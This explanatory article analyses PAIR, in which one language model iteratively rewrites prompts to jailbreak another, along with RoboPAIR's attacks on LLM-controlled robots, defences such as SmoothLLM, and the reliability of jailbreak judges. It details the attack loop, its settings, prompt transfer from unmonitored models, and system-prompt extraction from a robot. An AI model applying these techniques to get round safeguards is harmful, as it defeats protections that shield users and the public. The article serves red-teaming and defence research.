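# PAIR: automated black-box jailbreaking with an attacker language model

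## How PAIR works and the research it came from

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) is an automated method for testing a language model's safeguards. One language model, the attacker, writes prompts intended to get a forbidden answer from another, the target. After each attempt, the attacker receives the target's answer and a score for it, then revises its prompt. This repeats until an answer counts as a success or the attacker reaches its limit on attempts. Chao, Robey and four colleagues, all at the University of Pennsylvania, introduced the method in October 2023 in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*.

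The researchers presented PAIR at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, revised the paper in July 2024 and published it at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in 2025. The experiments changed between versions, so it matters which version a figure comes from. The early abstract lists Google's PaLM among the targets, and the later one lists Gemini. The later experiments also use Mixtral as the attacker model, and Mixtral came out in December 2023, two months after the first version of the paper.

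A year after PAIR's first version, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) described it in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* as a widely used stress test for commercial models. They cited published tests of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models.

### Jailbreaks, red teaming and access

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its safety training should have led it to refuse. The model may refuse the same request whenever a user states it plainly, but answer it when the user rewords it or adds other material around it.

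Red teaming is the deliberate search for such inputs so that developers can fix the weakness. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term to US military simulations of the 1960s, in which planners took the Soviet side to anticipate its moves. Early red teaming of language models was largely manual. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's early efforts. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types of model they tested showed no such trend.

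The attacks available to a tester depend on their access to the model. A tester with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Black-box access only allows sending prompts and reading answers. Ordinary customers of commercial chatbots and most outside researchers have black-box access, so an attack that needs nothing more can test a product as people use it.

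### What was missing in 2023

By mid-2023, many jailbreaks written in ordinary, readable language, known as prompt-level attacks, were in circulation. A person can read one and see roughly what it exploits, but someone has to think of it first. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described this work as laborious and introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) as an alternative that needs no human author.

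GCG is a token-level attack: it optimises a string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The user's request stays as it is, and the algorithm adds a suffix to it. The aim is to make the model open its answer with a phrase of agreement, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will usually go on. If x stands for the request plus the suffix and y* for the desired opening, GCG tries to minimise the loss

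L(x) = −log p(y* | x),

which falls as the opening becomes more probable. Text comes in discrete tokens, so the algorithm cannot slide smoothly downhill. It uses the gradient to estimate, for each position in the suffix, which replacement tokens would lower the loss most. From these candidates it draws a random batch of single-token swaps, runs the model on each to find the exact loss, keeps the best swap and starts again. At the usual settings, 500 steps with 512 candidates each, this comes to 256,000 queries per request.

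The method worked well on open models, and Zou and colleagues used it to elicit 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open-weight chat model. Suffixes found on open models sometimes worked on closed ones too, with success rates of up to 84 percent against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1 percent against Claude. But the search had to run on a model whose weights the attacker held, and it did not use the closed model's answers to improve the suffixes. The suffixes also tended to look like gibberish, so a developer could learn little from them about what went wrong.

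PAIR was meant to produce attacks as readable as the hand-written ones, but automatically and with only black-box access. Having one language model test another was the obvious way to do this, and it had a precedent. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-stage process in which one model generates test questions, the target replies, and a classifier picks out the harmful replies. The target was a chatbot based on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model. Half a million questions, generated from a one-line instruction, drew 18,444 replies that the classifier counted as offensive, or 3.7 percent. Reinforcement learning raised the share above 40 percent but made the questions less varied. In that run, 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the question-writing model had settled on one pattern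 that worked.

Perez and colleagues were surveying a model for failures, so any offensive reply to any question counted as a find. PAIR starts from one fixed request that the target ought to refuse and tries to get the target to comply. The earlier work used scores to shape the test questions through resampling or retraining, whereas PAIR's attacker model needs no training and is given the text of the target's refusal before it writes the next prompt. Chao and colleagues took the idea from social engineering, in which con artists talk people into things and adjust their story when they meet resistance.

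### From image classifiers to prompts

Before working on jailbreaking, several of PAIR's authors studied adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that they look unchanged to a person but are mislabelled by a classifier. In the 2010s researchers proposed many defences, but new attacks broke most of them. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, called this situation untenable and set out to train classifiers with a provable guarantee against such attacks.

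Their guarantee starts from a limit on the attacker: no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. For an image x and a network f, the outputs an attacker can reach then form the set

Z(x) = { f(x + Δ) : ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε },

where Δ is the change to the image. This set has too irregular a shape to search exactly. Wong and Kolter therefore enclosed it in a larger, convex set, by replacing each unit's nonlinear response with a few linear inequalities. If the correct label still beats every other label everywhere in the larger set, no permitted change can fool the classifier. A single backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a valid bound, which makes the check cheap enough to use in training. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they trained a network with a provable error below 5.8 percent against any attack with ε = 0.1. The check raises some false alarms, but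 it never misses an attack within the limit.

Eric Wong later moved to Penn, where Hassani and Pappas were supervising Robey's doctorate on related questions. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), collects that work in three parts that roughly follow the history of the field. The first part deals with small perturbations of images and includes a chapter on the middle ground between average and worst-case performance. The second deals with data that differ from the training data, such as medical images from a new hospital. The third deals with jailbreaking and opens with a chapter on PAIR. Wong and J. Zico Kolter both sat on the thesis committee, and Kolter also co-wrote the GCG paper, so PAIR and GCG, which later papers often compare, came from connected groups of researchers.

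Early in 2023, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) extended black-box attacks from images to prompts. Their paper, *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, looks for prompts that make a model misbehave when the attacker can only query it. Patrick Chao, later the first author of PAIR, was joint first author. The method treats a short string of tokens as a point in a continuous space. It snaps the point to the nearest real tokens, feeds the result to the model and computes a loss from the output, and an optimiser that needs no gradients then proposes the next point. One of the two optimisers, Square Attack, was originally used to attack image classifiers. In one demonstration, a few nonsense tokens in front of a request for a picture of a mountain made an image generator produce dogs. The search still needed many queries, with a limit of 5,000 prompts for the easier image tasks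 and 10,000 for the hardest, and the prompts it found were still mostly gibberish. PAIR keeps the black-box access but uses a language model to propose the next candidate.

The group carried two practices over from its work on images to language models. It specifies a threat model, which states what the attacker may know and do, because a success rate means little without one. It also develops attacks and defences side by side. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which proposed a defence against jailbreaks, came out a week before PAIR, and members of the group later helped build the benchmark JailbreakBench.

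The mathematical bound from work on classifiers does not carry over to PAIR. An attack on an image classifier starts from a clean image, so one can measure how far the altered image is from the original. A prompt has no clean original, as Maus and colleagues pointed out, because the attacker writes it from scratch. PAIR may change every word as long as the request gets through, and nobody has a list of all the prompts that would do that, let alone a convex set that contains them. A failed run therefore shows only that this attacker model found no jailbreak within this budget, which is much weaker evidence than a certificate.

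### The algorithm

Fix a request that the target should refuse. PAIR looks for a prompt P such that

JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is a response sampled from the target model given P.

JUDGE is a function that returns 1 if the response counts as a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The in-loop judge is the classifier or language model that performs this function during a run. In some versions, it scores the response from 1 to 10, and only scores at or above a threshold, often 10, count as jailbreaks.

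Language models usually sample their responses, picking words with some randomness, so the same prompt may get a refusal one time and a full answer the next. Maus and colleagues had looked for prompts with a low average loss over many responses. PAIR needs only one response that passes, so a prompt that succeeds in a run may fail when tried again.

A run repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model generates a candidate prompt P. Its standing instructions name the request and describe its role as a red-teaming assistant.
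2. The target model receives P and produces a response R.
3. The in-loop judge scores the pair.
4. If the score falls short, the program adds P, R and the score to the attacker model's conversation, and the attacker model refines its prompt. Before writing the new version it writes a short assessment of what went wrong and what to improve, which also leaves a record a person can read afterwards.

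The attacker model sees the whole history of its conversation, including every prompt it has tried, every answer and every score. The target model sees only the current prompt, which arrives as the opening message of a new conversation, so it has no record of earlier attempts. PAIR therefore produces single-message jailbreaks, unlike attacks that gradually lead a model to comply over many turns of one chat. A real service could in principle detect a run of similar requests from one account, but the basic algorithm does not model that defence.

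Each such conversation by the attacker model is called a stream. PAIR runs N streams in parallel, each limited to a depth of K attempts. It stops as soon as the in-loop judge accepts a response in any stream, or when every stream has used up its attempts. The target therefore receives at most N × K queries per request. The revised paper uses N = 30 and K = 3, for a maximum of 90 queries.

Greater depth gives the attacker model more feedback to learn from, while more streams give it more fresh starts, which helps when an early idea leads nowhere. If each stream had an independent 5 percent chance of success, thirty streams would have a chance of 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent, of producing at least one success. Real streams are not fully independent, since the same attacker model writes all of them, but the calculation shows why an attack success rate, the share of requests for which an answer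 counts as a jailbreak, means little without the number and depth of the streams used.

As a harmless example, suppose an operator has told a chatbot never to discuss cooking, and the test request is for a method of poaching an egg. On one stream's first attempt, the attacker model sends a fairly direct prompt, the target refuses, and the in-loop judge scores the response 1 out of 10. The attacker model writes in its assessment that the prompt named the forbidden subject outright, then rewords the request. The target's second response discusses eggs in general but gives no method, and it scores 4. The attacker model writes that the target is now discussing the subject but hasn't given instructions, so its third prompt is more specific about what the answer should contain. The target explains how hot the water should be and how long to wait. The judge scores this response 10, the program saves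 the prompt and the answer, and all the other streams stop too.

The in-loop judge's scores guide the search as well as measure its results. If the judge had wrongly given the general talk about eggs a 10, the run would have ended with a prompt that didn't work. A low score for a real recipe would have led the attacker model to revise a prompt that already worked.

### RoboPAIR

In 2024, members of the group applied the method to robots controlled through a language model. Robey and colleagues tested three systems: NVIDIA's Dolphins, a self-driving model with public weights; a wheeled Clearpath Jackal with a planner based on GPT-4o; and the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that takes spoken commands. They tried to make each system perform seven harmful actions, with five attempts per action.

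Ordinary PAIR succeeded in only 9 of 35 trials on the driving model, 5 of 35 on the Jackal and 17 of 35 on the robot dog. Its prompts tended to ask for information when the test called for action, and when the target did produce code, the code often called functions that the robot did not have. RoboPAIR gives the attacker model and the in-loop judge instructions specific to the robot, and the attacker's instructions include a description of the robot's programming interface. It also adds a syntax checker, a language model that scores whether the robot could run the code. The run stops when both scores reach their thresholds or after ten rounds. With these changes, the attack succeeded in all 35 trials on each of the three systems.

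That result owes a good deal to how easy the robots were to jailbreak. Two kinds of fixed, hand-written prompt, used without any search, succeeded in 30 to 35 of the 35 trials on each system, and Robey and colleagues themselves asked whether automated attacks were necessary here. Because such simple methods succeeded in most trials, the test cannot show much about how strong a search is. It does show that PAIR's success with chatbots carries over poorly to a new setting until somebody rewrites its instructions.

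The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) lists two limits of such attacks, heavy computation and the need for considerable access to the target. The first seems inconsistent with a limit of ten rounds. The second is better supported, because although RoboPAIR uses no gradients, even on the model whose weights are public, it does need to know the robot's interface. For the robot dog, the black-box case, the researchers first got the system to disclose its hidden instructions, then ran the search on a copy through OpenAI's interface, and then read the finished prompts aloud to the robot.

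Harm is also harder to define for a robot. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine if it goes into a mug but not if it goes onto someone's hand. The two commands may be nearly the same, so a rule about forbidden topics is of little use. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for several layers of safeguards that take the surroundings into account.

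RoboGuard, from *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), which Robey co-wrote, is an earlier attempt at one such layer. According to *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), a language model adapts general safety rules to the scene and writes them as formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against these formulas before anything moves. In some tests against RoboPAIR, the attacker model learned the guardrail's verdict, its map of the scene or its full reasoning. RoboGuard recovers some of the rigour of the image work because a plan is a sequence of known actions that a program can check exactly, but the result still depends on the language model having written the right formulas.

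## What the authors' own experiments found

The experiments tested PAIR on chat models in two rounds, one for the 2023 paper and one for the 2024 revision. In both rounds, success depended mostly on the target model. PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on nearly every request and GPT-4 on roughly half, but it rarely succeeded against Llama-2 or Claude-2.

### The two rounds side by side

In their first round of experiments, Chao and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests released with GCG. They chose the 50 to cover the collection's range, since many of its requests are near-duplicates (24 ask how to build a bomb). Vicuna was the attacker model. GPT-4 judged responses during the attack and also did the final grading, and only a score of 10 out of 10 counted as a success. The target models ran at a temperature of zero, so they always chose the most likely next token,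 and their answers were cut off after 150 tokens, or roughly a hundred words.

The second round of experiments used requests from JailbreakBench. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers calculated costs and success rates in incomparable ways and often withheld their jailbreak prompts. Their benchmark supplies 100 requests in ten categories, a standard grading procedure and an archive of successful jailbreak prompts. It leaves out requests that no text model could fulfil, such as AdvBench's request for a music video. They chose Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, as the judge partly because anyone can run the same copy and partly because it rarely counts a harmless answer as a jailbreak, although it also misses many real jailbreaks.

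| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 50 from AdvBench | 100 from JailbreakBench |
| Attacker model | Vicuna | Mixtral |
| Judge | GPT-4 | Llama Guard |
| Streams × depth | 20 × 3 | 30 × 3 |
| Maximum queries per request | 60 | 90 |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 100% | 88% |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 62% | 48% |
| PAIR on Llama-2 | 10% | 4% |
| PAIR on Claude-2 | 6% | 0% |
| GCG on Vicuna | 98% | 56% |
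| GCG on Llama-2 | 54% | 2% |

Every rate in the table was lower in 2024 than in 2023, even though PAIR was allowed 50 percent more queries per request. GCG's rate on Llama-2 fell the most, from 54 percent to 2 percent. In 2023, Llama-2 was the only model on which GCG clearly beat PAIR, and Chao and colleagues suggested that its extensive safety training had protected it against prompt-level attacks. In 2024, PAIR did better than GCG on Llama-2, succeeding on four requests to GCG's two.

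The requests, the judge, the attacker model and some of the target versions all changed between the two rounds, so we cannot attribute the difference to a single cause. The GCG result narrows the possible causes slightly, because GCG uses no attacker model and Llama-2 is an open-weight model that a provider cannot silently update. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao and colleagues also found low scores for GCG and attributed them mainly to harder requests and a stricter classifier. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the two factors separately.

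Some of the rates also rest on very few cases. With 50 requests, each one changes the rate by two percentage points, so PAIR's 6 percent on Claude-2 in 2023 comes from three successes. An appendix to the revised paper reprints the 2023 results but labels the PaLM-2 figures "Gemini" and gives GCG's query count as 5,120 instead of 256,000, so the original version is the safer source for those results.

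In *JailbreakBench*, Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with a popular hand-written template from a public website, which they used without any search. On Vicuna, the template succeeded on 79 percent of the requests and PAIR on 82 percent. On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the template failed every time, probably because OpenAI had blocked it, while PAIR succeeded on 76 and 50 percent. A high score on Vicuna is therefore weak evidence that a search method is effective. The GPT results are better evidence because PAIR found prompts that worked on models where a well-known one did not.

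### The cost of a success

The title of the PAIR paper refers to twenty queries, and the abstract states more cautiously that the method often needs fewer. The averages behind this claim count only successful runs. In 2023 they were below twenty for five of the seven targets, but higher for Llama-2 (33.8) and Claude-1 (28.0). In 2024 they were above twenty for GPT-3.5 (33.0), GPT-4 (23.7) and Gemini (23.5).

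A tester also pays for the runs that fail. Chao and colleagues do not include these in their averages, but a simple calculation from their figures adds them back. Let s be the success rate, q the average number of queries in a successful run and B the maximum per request. If every failed run uses its whole budget, the cost per success is

(s × q + (1 − s) × B) / s.

Counting the queries spent on failed attempts, the 2024 figures for GPT-4 give (0.48 × 23.7 + 0.52 × 90) / 0.48, or about 121 queries per success. The equivalent is about 22 for Vicuna and about 2,200 for Llama-2. On Claude-2 the researchers would have spent 9,000 queries without a success. The 2023 figures, based on a smaller budget of 60 queries, give about 53 for GPT-4, 574 for Llama-2 and 958 for Claude-2.

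*JailbreakBench* provides figures to compare with the estimates above. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR with the same attacker model, number of streams and depth as in the 2024 round, then divided all the queries in a test by the number of successes. They reported 120.6 queries per success for GPT-4 and 2,205 for Llama-2, both very close to the estimates, but 60.0 for Vicuna, nearly three times the estimate.

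The gap probably comes from running streams in parallel. One published record from the Vicuna test lists a success on the fifth query but 30 queries in total, because all 30 streams had sent their first prompts before the program stopped and the benchmark counts every prompt. Averaging only the queries up to the first success understates how many queries parallel search uses. The effect is largest on easy targets, where the first success comes early.

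PAIR still needs far fewer queries than GCG by this stricter measure. GCG needed 442,000 queries per success on Vicuna and 12.8 million on Llama-2, several thousand times as many as PAIR. The gap is smaller in tokens, with GCG using about 2,000 times as many as PAIR on Vicuna and about 1,100 times as many on Llama-2. It is smaller still in running time. In the 2023 round, Chao and colleagues reported an average of about five minutes for PAIR and 150 minutes for GCG, thirty times as long. GCG's queries are mostly quick checks of how probable a fixed opening is, which a graphics processor can do in large batches, whereas PAIR has to wait for three models to write or score text in turn. Query counts matter most to someone testing a commercial model through its interface, where each query costs money and may attract attention.

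### How much refinement contributes

Chao and colleagues named PAIR for iterative refinement and wrote that the procedure "critically relies" on the interaction between attacker and target, but they chose settings that leave little room for refinement within each conversation. In 2023, they let the attacker model hold conversations of up to eight attempts with GPT-3.5 on thirty tasks. Successes were most likely on the first or second attempt, with diminishing returns after that. Performance got worse at depths above 50, possibly because the attacker model had begun to repeat itself. They settled on many short streams of conversation, and in 2024 they added more streams but kept the same depth.

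The first attempt in any stream involves no refinement, since the attacker model has not yet seen an answer. The query totals in *JailbreakBench* allow an estimate of how many successes came at that stage. If the thirty streams move in step, each round takes 30 queries. For GPT-4, 50 successes at 120.6 queries per success come to 6,030 queries, or 201 rounds. The 50 failed requests account for 150 of these rounds if each ran for the full three. That leaves 51 rounds for the 50 successes, so 49 must have come in the first round and one in the second.

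By the same reasoning, at least 71 of the 76 successes on GPT-3.5 came in the first round, compared with between 54 and 68 of the 82 on Vicuna. The estimate would change if some failed requests had stopped early, but it suggests that PAIR worked on the two GPT models mainly by sampling thirty different opening prompts. The feedback seems to have added a substantial number of successes only on Vicuna, which a stock template could already jailbreak.

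The authors' ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed, give a less clear picture. In 2023 they used PaLM-2 as the target:

| Version of PAIR | Success rate | Average queries in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full version, Vicuna as attacker | 72% | 14.6 |
| Without example prompts in the attacker's instructions | 70% | 21.3 |
| Without the written self-assessment | 56% | 16.0 |
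| GPT-3.5 as attacker | 58% | 15.8 |

Removing the self-assessment lowered the success rate the most, from 72 to 56 percent. This is the paper's best evidence that refinement helps. The self-assessment field is empty on the first attempt because there is nothing to assess yet, so most of the drop should come from later attempts. But removing the self-assessment also changes the attacker's standing instructions, which could affect the first attempt too. The drop amounts to eight requests out of 50, or about 1.7 standard errors if one treats the two runs as independent samples, so it could be partly luck.

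In 2024, removing the examples lowered the success rate the most, from 93 to 76 percent, whereas in 2023 it had resulted in only one fewer successful jailbreak. The examples show the attacker model what kinds of approach to try, so they can improve the first attempt as much as the third. Chao and colleagues had noticed in 2023 that prompts written without the examples were more direct and less inventive. Because the attacker model had changed from Vicuna to Mixtral, the two results do not necessarily conflict, but neither supports a general rule about which part of PAIR matters most.

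The choice of attacker model also mattered. Vicuna was a better attacker than GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 did better on standard benchmarks. The researchers suggested that GPT-3.5's safety training held it back, that Vicuna may have followed the instructions given to the attacker more closely, and that they had more control over the output format with an open model like Vicuna.

None of these ablations removes the feedback. Without the self-assessment, the attacker model still sees the target's answer and its score. The experiments lack a control without feedback, which would compare ninety streams of depth one with thirty streams of depth three, using the same attacker model, requests and judge. Any advantage of the deeper streams would measure what refinement adds, and if there were none, PAIR's success would come from the attacker's instructions and repeated sampling. The first-round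 estimate above cannot replace this test, because the requests that still fail after thirty attempts are the hard ones, and nobody knows how many of them would have succeeded with another sixty fresh attempts.

### Transfer between models

In their 2023 experiments, Chao and colleagues tested whether PAIR's prompts transfer between models by taking the prompts that had succeeded on one target and sending them unchanged to the others. If the prompts transfer, as GCG's suffixes sometimes do, an attacker could find a working prompt on an unmonitored model and use it against another.

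| Prompts found by | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 and Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 60% | 3% | 43% | – | 0% | 27% |
| PAIR on Vicuna | – | 0% | 12% | 6% | 0% | 18% |
| GCG on Vicuna | – | 0% | 10% | 4% | 0% | 6% |

The prompts PAIR found by attacking GPT-4 transferred to other models much better than those it found by attacking Vicuna. This is likely because almost anything works on Vicuna, so success there is weak evidence that a prompt will work on a better-defended model. No prompt transferred to either Claude model, although PAIR had occasionally succeeded when attacking each of them directly.

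The researchers concluded that PAIR's prompts transfer more readily than GCG's. They argued that readable prompts exploit weaknesses that language models share because of their similar training, and that companies may already have patched their models against GCG's suffixes. Their results give only modest support for the conclusion. Of the prompts that succeeded on Vicuna, 50 from PAIR and 49 from GCG, six of PAIR's and five of GCG's worked on GPT-3.5, and three and two worked on GPT-4. PaLM-2 was the only model with much of a difference, at nine against three.

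Patching complicates such comparisons because a transfer rate for a commercial model describes the model as it was when tested. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao and colleagues measured a 34 percent success rate for GCG suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 in March 2024. By the time they released the prompts, the rate had fallen to about 5 percent, which they attributed to safety patches.

### Tests against two defences

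Both defences that the authors tested sit outside the model, so an operator can add them without retraining anything. The perplexity filter blocks prompts that do not look like ordinary text. For a prompt of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

which is high when a language model finds each token surprising given the ones before it. In *JailbreakBench*, the cut-off is the highest perplexity of any plain request in the benchmark, as measured by Vicuna. GCG's suffixes tend to land above it, but PAIR's readable prompts give the filter little to catch.

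SmoothLLM, a defense that four of PAIR's six authors developed, relies instead on the brittleness of GCG suffixes. Robey and colleagues found that changing a tenth of a suffix's characters at random could push the attack's success rate below 1 percent. SmoothLLM therefore makes N copies of each incoming prompt and alters q percent of the characters in each, for instance by swapping in random ones. It sends all the copies to the model and checks which answers are jailbreaks. If more than half are, it returns one of those; otherwise it returns one of the safe answers.

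The vote magnifies whatever happens to a single copy. If α is the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence works about 99 percent of the time. With α = 0.3 it works only 15 percent of the time, so voting then leaves the user worse protected than a single altered copy would. Robey and colleagues turned this into a guarantee by assuming that a suffix stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. The guarantee does not extend to PAIR, which has no separate suffix and whose prompts can keep their meaning despite a few typos.

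The 2024 round's results against defended models fit this account. On Vicuna, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate from 88 to 39 percent, while the perplexity filter only lowered it to 81 percent. GCG's success rate fell from 56 percent to 5 percent under SmoothLLM and 3 percent under the filter. SmoothLLM's random typos hurt PAIR more than the theory would suggest, but many of its prompts still worked.

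Results on GPT-3.5 are harder to interpret. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao and colleagues found that SmoothLLM lowered PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 76 to 12 percent, and the perplexity filter lowered it to 15 percent. The same filter stopped almost none of PAIR's prompts on Vicuna. The filter checks only the prompt, so either PAIR's prompts for GPT-3.5 had much higher perplexity than those for Vicuna, or many of them failed because the model answered differently when they were sent again. Resending the prompts with no defence would have shown which. Without that test, the large drops on GPT-3.5 are doubtful evidence for either defence.

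SmoothLLM also multiplies the number of model calls by N, the number of copies, and its random changes make ordinary prompts harder to understand. With 20 copies and 5 percent of the characters changed, Robey and colleagues saw accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, drop from 76.7 to 70.3 percent for Llama-2 and from 77.4 to 71.9 percent for Vicuna.

All these tests of PAIR used prompts that it had found on undefended models. The attacker model never saw a defended system's replies, so it could not revise its prompts in response. PAIR could do this without modification, since it needs only the system's replies. Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against a version of GCG built to attack it and found that version no stronger than the ordinary one, but they ran no such test with PAIR. The defended rates are therefore best read as lower bounds on what PAIR could achieve.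 Tests with fixed prompts can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and bypassed most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

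## Does a counted success mean a harmful answer?

In both rounds of PAIR experiments, the judge that scored answers during the search also did the final grading, so any answer it wrongly accepted counted as a success. How much this matters depends on how often the judge was wrong and in which direction.

### The judges' error rates

For the 2024 revision, Chao and colleagues collected 100 prompt-response pairs for AdvBench requests, about half of them real jailbreaks. Three experts labelled each pair, with 95 percent agreement, and the researchers compared the verdicts of six automated judges with the majority label. In the table, a false positive is a failed attempt that the judge classified as a jailbreak, and a false negative is a real jailbreak that it classified as a failure.

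| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Rules from the GCG paper | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| BERT (a small trained classifier) | 66% | 4% | 74% |

Suppose 50 of the 100 answers are real jailbreaks. Llama Guard would accept 53 percent of those (26.5 on average) and 7 percent of the other 50 (3.5), for a total of about 30. GPT-4 would accept 46.5 real jailbreaks and 8 failures, for a total of about 54. The same answers therefore give a success rate of 30 percent with Llama Guard and 54 percent with GPT-4. GPT-4's total is close to the true 50 partly because the real jailbreaks it misses offset some of the failures it accepts.

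They cancel less well on a target that rarely gives in. If α is the true share of jailbreaks among the answers, a judge reports

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real jailbreaks it accepts and FPR is its false-positive rate. With α at 5 percent, GPT-4 would report about 20 percent and Llama Guard about 9 percent, and roughly three-quarters of the accepted answers would be false with either judge.

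Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard even though GPT-4 agreed with the experts more often. They argued that it was more important to avoid counting harmless answers as jailbreaks than to catch every real one, even if this lowered the success rates of all attacks. They described Llama Guard's false-positive rate as the lowest of the six, but BERT's was lower. However, BERT was hardly usable because it missed three-quarters of the jailbreaks. These rates are based on about 50 answers of each kind, and Llama Guard's 7 percent represents only three or four harmless answers counted as jailbreaks.

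### Errors over ninety attempts

A false positive from the judge ends a PAIR run and counts as a success. If the judge misses a jailbreak, the attacker model tries again, and the judge may recognise the next one. These extra attempts help explain how PAIR could score 88 percent on Vicuna with a judge that recognised only 53 percent of the jailbreaks in the experts' sample.

Over many attempts, however, even a small false-positive rate can produce many false successes. If the target never really complies, and the judge wrongly accepts each answer with an independent probability f, the chance of at least one false success in 90 attempts is

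1 − (1 − f)⁹⁰.

This is about 9 percent when f is 0.1 percent, and 60 percent when f is 1 percent. If f were 7 percent, as measured for Llama Guard, it would be above 99 percent, so PAIR would appear to jailbreak almost any model on almost any request.

In the 2024 round, Llama Guard counted none of Claude-2's answers to the 100 requests as a success. At 90 attempts per request, that is about 9,000 answers without a false positive. If those answers were independent, the false-positive rate on them was very probably below 0.04 percent. Most of them were presumably plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. False positives are more likely on ambiguous answers, such as a story that plays along with the prompt but contains nothing usable. Models that refuse less firmly than Claude-2 probably give more of these, so the Claude-2 result is only weak evidence that the scores on Vicuna or Gemini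 are free of false positives.

The search may also favour such answers, because the attacker model revises its prompts to satisfy the judge. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) warned that grading an attack with the same measure it optimises invites substantial gaming. They compared 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences on a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours. The benchmark uses a separate classifier as the final grader and reserves 410 of the behaviours for the final test, so that nobody can tune an attack on them. They also checked candidate graders on difficult cases, including answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request.

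HarmBench also fixes the length of the answers, at 512 tokens. Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting alone could change an attack's success rate by up to 30 percent under the keyword-based grading common in earlier work. The PAIR experiments cut answers off after 150 tokens, so the grader sees little more than the opening of some answers.

HarmBench's classifier also makes mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared it with human labels on 596 answers. The classifier identified 97.4 percent of the jailbreaks, but about one in six of the answers it counted as jailbreaks was not one. Three general chat models used as judges counted fewer harmless answers as jailbreaks, in most cases, but identified only 6 to 65 percent of the real ones. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text reversed these chat models' verdicts 57 to 100 percent of the time.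 This matters for PAIR because 82 of its 88 counted successes on Vicuna could be found with role-playing prompts, which tend to produce answers framed as a story or written in a character's voice.

### Grading for usefulness

Many early graders counted any answer that was not a refusal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published 43 percent success rate on GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic, and found the answers mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has a language model rate each answer on three points:

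score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

The "refused" rating is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a response that agrees to help but contains no information.

Souly and colleagues checked this grader and several others against 1,361 answers that five paid labellers had rated. One of the others was the PAIR paper's judging prompt, which is used to rate how far an answer violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores were 0.152 too high on average, compared with 0.012 for StrongREJECT. Its ranking of attacks also correlated poorly with the labellers' ranking, at 0.249, compared with 0.846 for StrongREJECT and 0.900 for a small model trained to imitate StrongREJECT. These figures are based on average scores, whereas PAIR's 2023 round counted only answers scored 10 out of 10 as successes,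 so the bias in that round may have been smaller.

PAIR was one of the two most effective jailbreak methods under the stricter grading. Souly and colleagues tested 37 methods on 313 requests against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and most scored far lower than their inventors had reported. The other top method, Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP), also uses a language model to rewrite requests.

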